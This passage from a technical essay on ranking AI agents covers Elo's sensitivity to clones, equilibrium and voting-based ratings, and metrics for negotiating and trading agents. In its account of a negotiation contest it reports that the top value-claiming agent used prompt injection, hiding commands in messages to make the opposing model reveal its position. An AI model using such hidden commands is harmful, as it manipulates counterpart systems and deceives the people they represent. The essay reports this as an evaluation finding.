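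Clones also distort Elo when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C only about 63% of the time. Because most matches involve B, the large gap between A and C has little influence on the ratings.

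An evaluator could remove clones by hand, but it is often unclear whether two similar agents should count as one. Several ranking methods deal with clones automatically.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging in 2018. It begins with a table *A* of log-odds, where $A_{ij} = \ln(p_{ij}/p_{ji})$. Two imaginary players each choose a team, which is a set of weights over the agents. One player's payoff is the average log-odds that its team will beat the other's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its weights, so the equilibrium team *p*\* doesn't lose on average to any agent. Each agent's score is its average log-odds against that team:

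$$p^* = \arg\max_{p} \min_{q}\; p^{\top} A\, q \qquad \text{score}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, p^*_j$$

If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads the weights most evenly. With one copy each of rock, paper and scissors, every move gets a weight of one third. With three copies of scissors, each copy of scissors gets one ninth, and all the moves still score 0. Copies split the weight that a single copy would get, so adding them doesn't change any score.

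If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and every other agent's score is its result against that agent. In the example, X scores 0 and both Y and Z score −0.2, because each wins 45% of its matches against X. The method ranks Y and Z equally even though Y beats Z 95% of the time.

Nash averaging's weights can be computed quickly by linear programming, so most of the effort goes into collecting a reliable win rate for every pair. An adaptive schedule that skips lopsided pairings leaves some win rates very noisy, and a pair with a 100% win rate gives infinite log-odds. Nash averaging also works only for two-player zero-sum games.

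Balduzzi and colleagues also apply the method to agents and tasks. One imaginary player chooses agents to get a high score, and the other chooses tasks to make the score low. On results for 54 Atari games, a human tied for first place with the best programs of the time, although programs ranked ahead on the ordinary average. The equilibrium put its weight on games that were hard for the programs, so the tie reflects performance on those games rather than on typical ones.

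### α-Rank

α-Rank, which dates from 2019, imitates evolution. Imagine a population in which everyone uses the same agent. Now and then somebody tries another agent, which may spread through the whole population or die out. An agent's rank depends on the share of time that the population spends using it in the long run.

Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, give the probability of a switch that changes the payoff by Δ as

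$$\eta\,\frac{1 - e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1 - e^{-\alpha m \Delta}}$$

Here *η* is one divided by the number of possible switches, *m* is the population size and *α* is the strength of selection. When *α* is very large, every beneficial switch has probability *η* and harmful switches almost never happen. In the 70% cycle, the population moves from A to C, then to B and back to A, and spends a third of its time with each.

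In games with several seats, a separate population fills each seat, and the process moves between line-ups, which are complete assignments of agents to seats. α-Rank therefore works with any number of players and in general-sum games. But the number of line-ups grows quickly. With 12 agents and three seats, the evaluator needs an average payoff for each of 1,728 line-ups.

A very large *α* also makes the result depend only on which payoff is higher, so a win rate of 51% counts as much as 99%. Small errors in close pairings can therefore change the ranking. Rowland and colleagues calculate how many matches are enough to get every comparison right at a given confidence level. If payoffs run from −1 to 1 and the smallest difference that matters is 0.1, they need about 7,200 matches for each of the 100 line-ups of ten agents in two seats for 95% confidence. This bound is conservative. They also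 offer a schedule that stops sampling a comparison once its confidence intervals separate, but it never finishes if the two payoffs are exactly equal.

α-Rank isn't immune to clones. In the single-population version with strong selection, a population using paper has three ways to switch to scissors if there are three copies, so it leaves paper three times as fast. The long-run shares change from a third each to 43% for rock, 14% for paper and 14% for each copy of scissors.

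### Voting methods

Lanctot and colleagues treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents. In games where agents face each other, each match is a voter. The evaluator then combines the rankings with a rule from social choice theory, the mathematical study of elections. Because each voter supplies only an order, a task scored in dollars and a task scored in seconds can be combined without rescaling.

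Voting theorists have proved which voting rules have which useful properties. One property is choosing the Condorcet winner, the agent that beats every other agent in head-to-head votes, whenever there is one. Another is ignoring clones of agents. A third is population consistency, which means that if two groups of voters choose the same winner separately, they also choose it together.

| Rule | Picks the Condorcet winner | Ignores clones | Population consistency | Computing steps for *m* agents |
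|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, approval, Borda | No | No | Yes | *m* |
| Copeland | Yes | No | No | *m*² |
| Kemeny–Young | Yes | No | No | *m*! |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | Yes | Yes | No | *m*³ |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes | polynomial in *m*² |

No rule that always picks a definite winner can have both the first and third properties. Maximal lotteries avoid this limit by assigning each agent a probability instead. The method uses the vote margin between each pair of agents as the payoff in a zero-sum game, and the game's equilibrium gives the probabilities. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the agents with positive probability and repeat the calculation on the rest.

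In the X, Y and Z example, X wins the first round and Y beats Z in the second, so the order is X, Y, Z. In the 70% cycle, all three agents win together, which shows that no ranking can separate them. Lanctot and colleagues also found that voting methods could predict outcomes better than Elo in a seven-player game.

Like Elo, voting ignores margins of victory, so it is a poor choice when payoffs are already in a common unit such as money. The rules in the table can ignore copied agents, but unlike in Nash averaging, a copied task adds another vote. Lanctot and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the evaluator can give an important task more votes, but it also lets anyone who can add tasks influence the result.

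### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging doesn't extend easily to games with more than two players or to general-sum games, which can have many equilibria that imply different ratings. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and each scores 1 if both keep to the same side and 0 if they collide. If both always keep left, neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium in which keeping left looks better. The robots are also in equilibrium if both always keep right, or if both choose sides at random.

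Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid choosing between Nash equilibria by using coarse correlated equilibria. Imagine a referee who draws a line-up at random and tells each player which agent to use. The referee's probabilities *σ* are a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed agent. The rating of agent *a*′ is the change in payoff that player *p* would expect from making that commitment:

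$$r_p(a') = \sum_{a} \sigma(a)\,\big[\,G_p(a', a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\,\big]$$

where $G_p$ is the payoff of player *p* and $a_{-p}$ is the other players' part of the line-up. Ratings are never above 0, because no commitment pays at an equilibrium.

Many equilibria usually satisfy this condition, so the method looks for the one that makes the gain from the most tempting commitment as low as possible. It then fixes the ratings that reached this limit and repeats the step for the other agents until all are rated. Each step is a linear program, and the ratings are unique even if several equilibria produce them.

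In the corridor, the referee tosses a coin and sends both robots left or both right, so each always scores 1. A robot that always kept left would score 0.5 on average, so keeping left has a rating of −0.5, as does keeping right. Adding a copy of the left-keeping robot changes neither rating, because the referee can split the 50% probability of going left between the two copies.

Marris and colleagues prove that adding clones doesn't change deviation ratings in games with any number of players, including general-sum games. The ratings also don't change if a counterparty pays a fixed bonus to whichever agent it meets. This is useful in bargaining, where some buyers are richer than others.

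The calculation needs a payoff for every possible line-up, and it treats those payoffs as exact. In two-player zero-sum games with only one Nash equilibrium, deviation ratings equal the Nash averages, so they also rank Y and Z equally.

### Adding redundant prompts to a language-model ranking

Many public leaderboards collect prompts from users and rate language models by how often people or a judge prefer their answers. If users submit one kind of prompt very often, models that do well on it rise in the ranking. In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tested how repeated prompts affect such rankings.

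Liu and colleagues used 500 prompts and answers from 17 models of the 2024 generation. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged each pair of models eight times on each prompt, for 544,000 judgments in total. The researchers then treated the evaluation as a game with three players. One player chooses a prompt, and the other two, the king and the rebel, each choose a model. The king scores when its model's answer is better, and the prompt player scores when the prompt separates the two models. The rebel gets the opposite of the king's payoff, unless it picks the same model as the king, in which case it gets the worst possible score.

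Without extra prompts, the game-based rankings were close to Elo's, with a few models one or two places higher or lower. Liu and colleagues then added up to 500 copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. The model's Elo rank had dropped sharply by 250 copies, but it stayed first in both game-based rankings.

The copied prompts added no new information about any model, so the result supports the claim that clones can distort Elo and that equilibrium methods can prevent this. It doesn't show that Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best model, because Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge and, as Liu and colleagues warn, may have favoured its own answers.

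The choice of equilibrium mattered too. Liu and colleagues chose an equilibrium with a new measure of evenness rather than with deviation ratings. The new measure counts similar prompts or models as one. With the standard measure, copied prompts still changed the ranking. The new method guarantees a stable ranking only for exact copies, but near-copies changed it only gradually.

A separate simulation repeatedly added whichever new model would get the highest rating. With Elo ratings, the models specialised more and more in the skill that the first prompts happened to test most. With equilibrium ratings, they improved across several skills. Each simulated model was only a short list of skill levels, so this is weak evidence about how real developers would respond.

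### Objections to equilibrium rankings

**Small changes in the data can have large effects.** Suppose P beats Q 82% of the time and Q beats R 82% of the time, while P and R have played 100 matches. If P won 49 of them, the three agents form a cycle, and Nash averaging gives all of them a score of 0. If P won 51, it beats both other agents and gets all the weight. Q then drops from joint first to last with a score of −1.5, while R's score is −0.04.

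Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that equilibrium weights can jump, but prove that an equilibrium team for one table is still nearly unbeatable if the table changes slightly. An even mix of P and R, for example, loses only slightly to P after the change. This helps someone choosing a team of agents, but not someone reading the ranking. The practical remedy is to report how much the ranking varies with the data. An evaluator can resample the matches and recompute the scores, or use the method of Rowland and colleagues, which turns confidence intervals for the payoffs into intervals for α-Rank's weights.

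**An equilibrium can put no weight on the counterparties an agent will usually meet.** In the earlier example, one buying agent earned 12 from easy sellers and 4 from hard ones, and the other earned 14 and 1. Both earn less from hard sellers, so an equilibrium in which sellers are chosen to lower the score puts all its weight on hard ones and ranks the first agent higher. A company that meets easy sellers 85% of the time would earn more with the second.

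The result also depends on the scale of the scores. For the Atari games, Balduzzi and colleagues subtracted the lowest score in each game from every score, then divided by the highest of the resulting scores. Rescaling the scores for the two kinds of seller in the same way gives the first agent 0 and 1 and the second agent 1 and 0, so the agents tie.

Lanctot and colleagues criticise Nash averaging for discarding most of the tasks, needing comparable scores and being sensitive to which agents take part. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that users may have good reason to prefer their own weights. If the pool matches the counterparties an agent will meet, repeated entries are useful because they show which counterparties are common. Equilibrium weights make more sense when nobody knows the future mix of counterparties, or when entrants can add copies to improve their own position.

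**Equilibrium rankings are hard to explain.** Most people understand a win rate, but few can check an equilibrium over thousands of line-ups. Liu and colleagues argue that an equilibrium rating can be more informative because it can be split into contributions from each counterparty. In their test, the three models that tied for first place under coarse correlated equilibrium each gained most from comparisons with models of their own family and lost some to certain open-weight models. This breakdown shows where a rating comes from, but a reader still has to accept the weights used to calculate it. Voting rules are easier to justify because an evaluator can state a rule's properties without describing the calculation.

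Evaluators can also publish several rankings of the same results. Bailey (2025), in *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains*, did this for language-model agents that discussed policy questions. Some of the agents revised their own prompts between discussions. A judge then compared the agents' answers in pairs, and the agents that revised their prompts led on Elo, a version of Bradley–Terry that allows ties, and α-Rank. All three rankings used the same judge's verdicts, so their agreement shows that the lead doesn't depend on which of these methods is used, but it could still come from a biased judge. When such rankings disagree, the win rates for each pair of agents show which matches are responsible.

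## Measuring skill in negotiation

Elo, Nash averaging and deviation ratings all need a result for each match, so in a negotiation the evaluator first has to decide what counts as the result. Counting wins works badly, as Game Arena's bargaining game showed, because both sides can gain and an agent that refuses every deal never loses. A record of wins and losses also can't show whether a deal left an agent worse off than no deal. A useful measure compares each deal with what the agent would have had without it.

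### Reservation prices and surplus shares

A reservation price is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. If the buyer's is *b*, the seller's is *s* and they agree on a price *p*, the surplus is *b* − *s* and the two sides' shares of it are

$$\text{buyer's share} = \frac{b-p}{b-s} \qquad\qquad \text{seller's share} = \frac{p-s}{b-s}$$

In the earlier laptop example, with limits of $1,200 and $900, a price of $1,080 would give the buyer 40% of the surplus and the seller 60%. A price above $1,200 would give the buyer a negative share, so the buyer should walk away. If *b* is lower than *s*, no price suits both sides and the best result is no deal.

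The surplus share leaves out failed talks, and the deal rate doesn't measure how good the price was. Multiplying the two gives the agent's average share with each failure counted as zero. When the parties bargain over several terms at once, the total surplus also varies from deal to deal. Suppose three agents negotiate leases with the same landlords, and the rent, length and move-in date are all open.

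| Agent | Deal rate | Total surplus per deal | Agent's share | Total surplus per negotiation | Agent's gain per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 100% | $100 | 45% | $100 | $45 |
| K | 80% | $100 | 70% | $80 | $56 |
| L | 90% | $140 | 40% | $126 | $50 |

J closes the most deals, L creates the most value, and K earns the most for the tenant it represents. A tenant should choose K, while a website that wants both sides to come back might prefer L.

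The ranking of real agents also depends on the measure. De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, simulated a freight market with nine negotiating programs as shippers and nine as carriers. Every shipper negotiated with every carrier at once, and a matching procedure then paired each shipper with at most one carrier. A carrier's margin was the agreed price minus the route's reference price, or zero if it found no match. The simplest rule-based carrier had the highest match rate, 93%, but the lowest average margin, a loss of $45.80, which was worse than the zero it would have earned by making no deals. The carrier with the highest average margin, $98.50, found a match 79% of the time. Across the nine carriers, the rank correlation between match rate and margin was about −0.8.

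A higher deal rate can even indicate worse negotiation. Bergemann and colleagues included 200 listings in which the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so any deal would hurt at least one side. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 9.5%. An evaluator should report such deals separately, because an overall deal rate counts them as successes.

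The size of a percentage also depends on its base. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports that in retail price negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's, while weaker selling agents lost up to 14% of their profit. The two figures may describe similar sums of money. If an item costs the seller $850 and sells for about $1,000, a $20 price change is 2% of the price and 13% of the seller's profit.

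### A simulated counterparty with known limits

The simulated negotiator of Zhang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, comes from TERMS-Bench, a test of 13 agents from May 2026 that compares each agent with a computed optimum. The agent haggles over a single price with a program that has a private reservation price, a level of urgency and a stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The program is more likely to accept an offer when the offer is better, the program is more urgent or the deadline is closer, and it never accepts an offer beyond its limit. Otherwise it concedes part of the remaining distance to its reservation price *r*:

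$$p_k = p_{k-1} - \lambda\,(p_{k-1} - r) + \varepsilon$$

Here *p* is its price in each round, *ε* is noise, and *λ* is higher for urgent and conciliatory counterparties. Suppose a seller with a *λ* of 0.2 last asked for $100 and will accept no less than $60. Without noise, it next asks for $92 and then $85.60. GPT-5.2 writes the program's messages, but it can't change the price or the decision to accept.

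The program comes in six families, and the agent isn't told which one it faces.

| Family | What drives its decisions | What its messages reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mostly its private traits | Its real stance |
| Taciturn | Mostly its private traits | Little |
| Expressive | Mostly the agent's recent behaviour | Its real stance |
| Strategic | Mostly the agent's recent behaviour | Little |
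| Stochastic | Noisy prices | Little |
| Adversarial | Hard bargaining, usually with an aggressive stance | Pressure on the agent |

Each agent plays 100 episodes against each family in each of three situations: an ordinary negotiation, one in which the counterparty is in more of a hurry, and one in which no deal is possible. The agent is the buyer in half of these 1,800 episodes and moves first in half.

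| Agent | Deal rate when a deal was possible | Share of surplus in completed deals | Share counting failures as zero | Percentage of the computed optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 | 66.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 | 56.6% |
| Script that concedes 30% of the remaining distance | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 | 42.7% |
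| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 | 22.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Doubao differed by less than one point in deal rate, but Claude captured 0.69 of the surplus and Doubao 0.52. A simple script closed as many deals as Doubao. GLM-5.1 got the best prices but lost more deals. It also broke a rule, such as a price limit, in 1.3% of episodes, while Claude never did.

Averages over completed deals can also hide bad judgment about which deals to make. Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the agent resells what it buys and has costs to cover. The weakest agents all averaged margins of about 26% on the deals they closed, but the share of the available profit they failed to collect differed by tens of percentage points. GPT-4o-mini missed 80% of the available profit, compared with 29% for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because GPT-4o-mini walked away from two thirds of the scenarios and lost money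 on a third of the deals it made.

Comparing families of counterparties tests one ability at a time. All 13 models captured less surplus from counterparties whose messages gave honest clues than from similar ones whose messages gave few. The difference ranged from about 1 to 6 percentage points, and for nine models the confidence interval excluded zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages lead agents to concede too much.

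### Splitting the shortfall

Zhang and colleagues computed the optimum by dynamic programming, which starts from the last round and works backwards to find the best move in every situation. They then ran some of the agents again on the same episodes with extra information. In one run, the agent received the exact probabilities of the counterparty's private traits, given everything that had happened so far. In another, it learned the traits themselves. If *U* is the agent's average payoff, its shortfall from the optimum splits into

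$$U_{\text{best}} - U_{\text{base}} = \underbrace{(U_{\text{odds}} - U_{\text{base}})}_{\text{inference}} + \underbrace{(U_{\text{told}} - U_{\text{odds}})}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{(U_{\text{best}} - U_{\text{told}})}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose an agent earns $50 unaided, $54 when given the probabilities and $70 when told the counterparty's traits, while the optimum is $80. Of the $30 shortfall, $4 comes from reading the counterparty poorly (inference), $16 from not knowing its traits for certain (uncertainty), and $10 from playing badly even with full knowledge (control).

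| Agent | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

GPT-4o-mini bargained badly even when it knew everything about the counterparty. Claude Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from the probabilities but a great deal from the traits. Once it knew the traits, it beat the optimum, so its control share was negative. It could beat the optimum because that is the best policy for an agent that starts with only the general odds, and the researchers computed it on a simplified version of the game. The percentages are therefore a guide to what would help an agent, not exact shares of a whole. For GPT-4o-mini, improving its choice of offers is a higher priority than improving its reading of counterparties.

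A study of more complicated deals also found that knowing a counterparty's priorities doesn't reliably improve an agent's own payoff. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model negotiate a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some trials they gave one side a ranked list of the other's priorities. The agents' written reasoning described those priorities accurately and early. But when only the seller had the list, the buyer's payoff rose and the seller's fell, because sellers used the information to accommodate the buyer and asked for too little in return. The main experiment ran 100 trials per condition with Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model, and stronger models may make better use of the same information.

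This counterparty is a program, like the simulated customers in customer-service tests, and its rules make some tactics less risky than they would be with a person. It can break off talks only after several rounds, and only if the current offer is beyond its limit. A buyer can therefore open with an insulting offer without risking a walkout, while a human seller might stop replying. The optimum has the same flaw, because it is the best way to bargain with this program.

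Zhang and colleagues repeated the test for 11 models with price data for 831 Amazon products and got a similar ranking (rank correlation 0.90). This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on invented prices. It is weak evidence of how the models would rank when negotiating with people, because the counterparty followed the same rules as before. Zhang and colleagues list human studies among the next steps.

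### Round robins in both roles

Live counterparties are more realistic, and a round robin can have every agent both buy and sell. In the largest contest of this kind, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025) invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in the results came from the instructions. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a lease, a job offer or the price of a chair. The organisers scored each agent on the value it claimed for itself, the total value of its deals, the impression it left on its counterparts, and how few turns it needed.

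Before the final, the organizers estimated how many negotiations each agent needed by repeatedly resampling results from a preliminary round. With 100 to 200 negotiations per agent, the same prompt usually won at least 95% of these simulated contests, so they chose 200.

Agents whose prompts stressed warmth reached more deals but claimed less value per deal. Agents with dominant prompts claimed more value per deal but created less joint value. Warmth was not randomly assigned, so other features of the warm prompts may explain part of the pattern. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made the other model reveal its position. Its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4% of the contest. Its success also depended on the pool of opponents, which all ran on the same model and had the same weakness. The overall winner prepared in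 detail before each negotiation and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 99th for value created.

The counterparts that gave those ratings were language models. Vaccaro and colleagues also had people negotiate with the agents, and their ratings correlated with the models' at 0.54, so the models' ratings are a rough guide to how people would feel.

An agent can rank differently as a buyer and as a seller. Bergemann and colleagues scored five models by multiplying surplus share by deal rate. The top two were o3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, in that order, in both roles, but DeepSeek-V3 came third as a buyer and last as a seller. A company that only buys would miss this difference if it saw only an average over the two roles.

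A round robin gives a fair comparison only if every agent's average covers the same opponents. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts. The two sides agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. The table shows the percentage of the surplus that the buyer captured in negotiations between the three companies' strongest models in the study. Each entry covers about 240 negotiations.

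| Buyer | Seller: GPT-5.2 | Seller: Gemini-3-Pro | Seller: Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54.3 | 53.9 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1 | 61.2 | 91.4 |

Liang and Xu average only the pairings between different companies, which makes Gemini the best buyer with 66.7%, followed by Qwen with about 60% and GPT-5.2 with 54.7%. But Qwen captured more than Gemini from each of the three sellers. Gemini's average is higher because it includes the Qwen seller, which concedes easily, while Qwen's doesn't. With self-play included, Qwen is first with 70.6%, ahead of Gemini with 62.4%.

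Self-play results can't rank buyers because they also depend on the model's skill as a seller. Qwen's 91.4% against itself reflects a strong buyer and a very weak seller, and GPT-5.2's 37.9% reflects a weak buyer and a strong seller.

The conditions of a negotiation also affect its outcome. Liang and Xu told both sides how much each extra round would cost them. In self-play, these costs accounted for 90% of the explained variation in buyers' shares, and the strength of the model accounted for 8%. All the factors together explained only 15% of the total variation, so a company could easily attribute a good deal to its agent's skill when it came from the client's low cost of waiting or from luck.

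Most tournaments test pairs of agents in isolation, but in a real market several agents compete for the same customer. The freight tournament included this competition. One carrier had learned by reinforcement learning to bargain with a single shipper at a time. With nine carriers and nine shippers, it found a match in 62% of negotiations and had the second-highest margin. When only seven shippers took part, its match rate fell to 16% because other carriers offered better prices, and its margin dropped to fifth-highest.

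De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also tested nine language models that ran on a single computer. One of them, deepseek-r1:70b, found a match only 2.5% of the time because it kept exceeding the 90-second limit for a reply. This result depends on the hardware as well as the model, so it is weak evidence of how well the model bargains.

### Separating the seller's agent from the buyer's

In a round robin the evaluator controls who meets whom. In a live market people sell different things to different buyers, and a price reflects the item and both agents. A regression can separate them, under certain conditions:

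$$\text{price} = \text{item effect} + \text{seller's agent effect} + \text{buyer's agent effect} + \text{error}$$

Each item has its own effect, so the fact that a snowboard costs more than a book isn't counted as evidence of good bargaining. Each agent's effect is measured relative to a reference agent, whose effect is set to zero.

Anthropic used this method in Project Deal, its market for employees' belongings. Claude asked each participant what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and each participant's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

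Anthropic fitted the regression to all 782 deals from the four parallel runs, with an extra term for each run. Sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more for the same item than sellers represented by Haiku, the weaker model, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Their *p*-values, 0.030 and 0.015, imply 95% intervals of roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for the seller's effect and $0.50 to $4.40 for the buyer's.

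For an item that would sell for $20 between two Haiku agents, the model predicts:

| | Haiku buys | Opus buys |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku sells | $20.00 | $17.55 |
| Opus sells | $22.68 | $20.23 |

Estimating these effects requires the same item to sell more than once, with different agents involved. An item that sells once contributes nothing to the estimates, because its item effect fits its price perfectly. In Project Deal, 161 items sold at least twice. The two runs in which everyone had Opus add no comparison between the models, but they provide more prices for each item, which makes the item effects more precise.

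The sellers' and buyers' agents must also vary independently of each other. If Opus sellers met only Opus buyers and Haiku sellers met only Haiku buyers, the evaluator would see prices of $20.23 and $20.00 and could estimate only the sum of the two effects on price, 23 cents. The choice of model would seem not to matter, although each side gains about $2.50 from having the better one. If every buyer used Opus, the evaluator couldn't estimate the buyer's effect, and its estimate of the seller's effect would apply only to sales to Opus buyers. With many agents, a chain of deals has to connect all of them, as with ratings.

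Finally, the choice of agent must be unrelated to anything else that affects the price, which random assignment ensures. If participants had picked their own agents, keen bargainers might have picked Opus, and the effects of their instructions and asking prices would have looked like the model's skill. In a similar case from Project Deal, sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices, the remaining difference was about $1 and not statistically significant.

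### When the effects don't add

The regression assumes that a better seller gains the same amount whoever is buying. This is often a fair approximation for surplus shares. Adding a buyer effect and a seller effect to the overall average reproduces all nine entries in Liang and Xu's table to within three points, and the 25 entries in Bergemann and colleagues' bargaining matrix to within about four.

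A single "buyer effect" works less well for two OpenAI models of different strength. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2 as the buyer raised the buyer's share by 2.7 points (from 35.2% to 37.9%) when the seller was GPT-5.2, and by 10.4 points (from 41.9% to 52.3%) when the seller was GPT-5-mini. The buyer effect is therefore an average that depends on the pool of sellers. It is about 6.6 points if the two sellers are equally common and 9.6 if nine in ten are GPT-5-mini. The evaluator can add a term for each combination of buyer and seller, as long as every combination occurs in the data, or publish a table of the results for each pairing.

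The model also measures the effect in dollars, so it assigns Opus the same $2.68 gain on a $5 toy as on a $65 bicycle. But Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $30 more than Haiku did, and a few items like this could account for much of the average. Using the logarithm of the price makes the effects proportional to the item's value, and using surplus shares makes them relative to what each side could have gained.

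### The $5.55 gap in Project Deal

When Opus sold to Haiku, the average price was $24.18, and when Opus sold to Opus it was $18.63, a difference of $5.55. The regression attributes $2.45 to the buyer's agent. Because the seller is Opus in both groups, the additive model predicts a gap of only that amount for the same items, which leaves $3.10 unexplained.

One possible explanation for the gap is that Haiku buyers bought more of the expensive items, since the two averages cover different goods. If every item cost either $10 or $50, a difference of eight percentage points in the share of expensive items would be enough to produce a gap of $3.10.

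Another possible explanation is an interaction, in which Opus sellers do especially well against Haiku buyers. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Suppose an Opus buyer saved $5.55 compared with a Haiku buyer when dealing with an Opus seller, and the regression weighted both kinds of seller equally. For the average saving to be $2.45, an Opus buyer would then have to pay a Haiku seller $0.65 more than a Haiku buyer would. A stronger buyer seems unlikely to pay a weak seller more. The regression that Anthropic describes has no interaction term, and adding one would help to settle the question.

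The regression's figures are therefore a more accurate guide than the raw gap to what a better agent is worth. A paired comparison supports them. For 44 items that Opus sold in one of the mixed runs and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. This is higher than $2.68 partly because the comparison doesn't adjust for differences in the buyers' agents.

Even so, the regression uses only completed deals, and Anthropic warns that these aren't a random sample. Random assignment made the two groups of participants comparable, but the agents then decided which deals to make. If Opus was better at finding promising deals, the estimates may overstate how much better it bargains.

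Selection can also lower a strong agent's average price. Suppose a seller will take $10 for a lamp. A weak agent sells it only when a keen buyer offers $20, while a strong agent also sells it for $12 when the only buyer is reluctant. If the two situations are equally common, the weak agent's average price is $20 and the strong agent's is $16, even though the strong agent earns more for its client. This may have happened to some extent in Project Deal, where Opus's items were somewhat more likely to sell.

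The evaluator can avoid both problems by counting every item a participant listed. An unsold item scores zero, and a sold one scores its price minus the seller's minimum, which participants gave in their interviews. Comparing these scores between people with Opus and people with Haiku keeps the benefit of random assignment, because nobody drops out of the comparison. But the scores then reflect finding buyers as well as haggling with them. The same calculation is harder for buyers, since it requires knowing what each item was worth to each possible buyer.

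Agents in the same market also affect one another's results. Participants with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku, some of which Haiku's clients might otherwise have made. The estimates therefore describe the advantage of having the better agent when others don't. The model predicts that prices would rise by only 23 cents if everyone switched from Haiku to Opus.

Asking the participants would not have revealed the difference. Their average fairness ratings for the deals, on a scale from 1 to 7, were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce.

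## Measuring skill in trading

Trading profit is already in dollars, so the evaluator doesn't have to work out what each deal was worth, as they would in a negotiation. But a profit can come from luck, a rising market or weak rivals, and how much each matters depends on whether the agent's orders move prices.

An agent trading $10,000 in large American shares is too small to affect prices noticeably, so the evaluator's main problems are luck and the direction of the market. In a small market, or with large orders, the agent's trades change the price, other traders respond, and the agent's profit depends on who those traders are. The evaluator then has to choose a pool of counterparties, as in bargaining.

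### Market direction and risk

An agent that holds shares in a rising market will make money even without skill. The usual correction is to compare it with buy-and-hold, a benchmark that buys the same assets on the first day and keeps them. The comparison also has to allow for how much the agent held. If the market rises 10%, an agent that borrowed to hold twice its capital in shares might gain 17%. That beats the market, but buy-and-hold with the same borrowing would have gained 20%, less interest. If the market falls 10%, an agent that keeps half its money in cash loses only 5%, which beats buy-and-hold without any skill.

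A regression of the agent's return $r_t$ in each period on the market's return $m_t$ separates the two parts:

$$r_t = \alpha + \beta\, m_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here *β* is the agent's average exposure to the market (2 for the borrower and 0.5 for the cautious agent), and *α* is the average return that this exposure doesn't explain. The noise, $\varepsilon_t$, is usually much larger than *α*.

Evaluators also need to adjust for risk, because an agent can raise its expected profit just by betting more. The Sharpe ratio divides the average return above the interest rate by the standard deviation of returns. To annualize a ratio calculated from daily returns, evaluators multiply it by √252, the square root of the number of trading days in a year. If interest is zero, an agent that earns 12% a year with a standard deviation of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 1.2, and one that earns 12% with a standard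 deviation of 40% has a ratio of 0.3. Doubling the first agent's bets would earn 24% with a standard deviation of 20%, which is still half the second agent's.

### How long a test has to run

If returns are independent from day to day, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio after *T* years is roughly 1/√*T*. A standard sample-size calculation then gives how long a test must run to show that an agent's ratio is above zero.

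| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years for an even chance of detecting it | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.4 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

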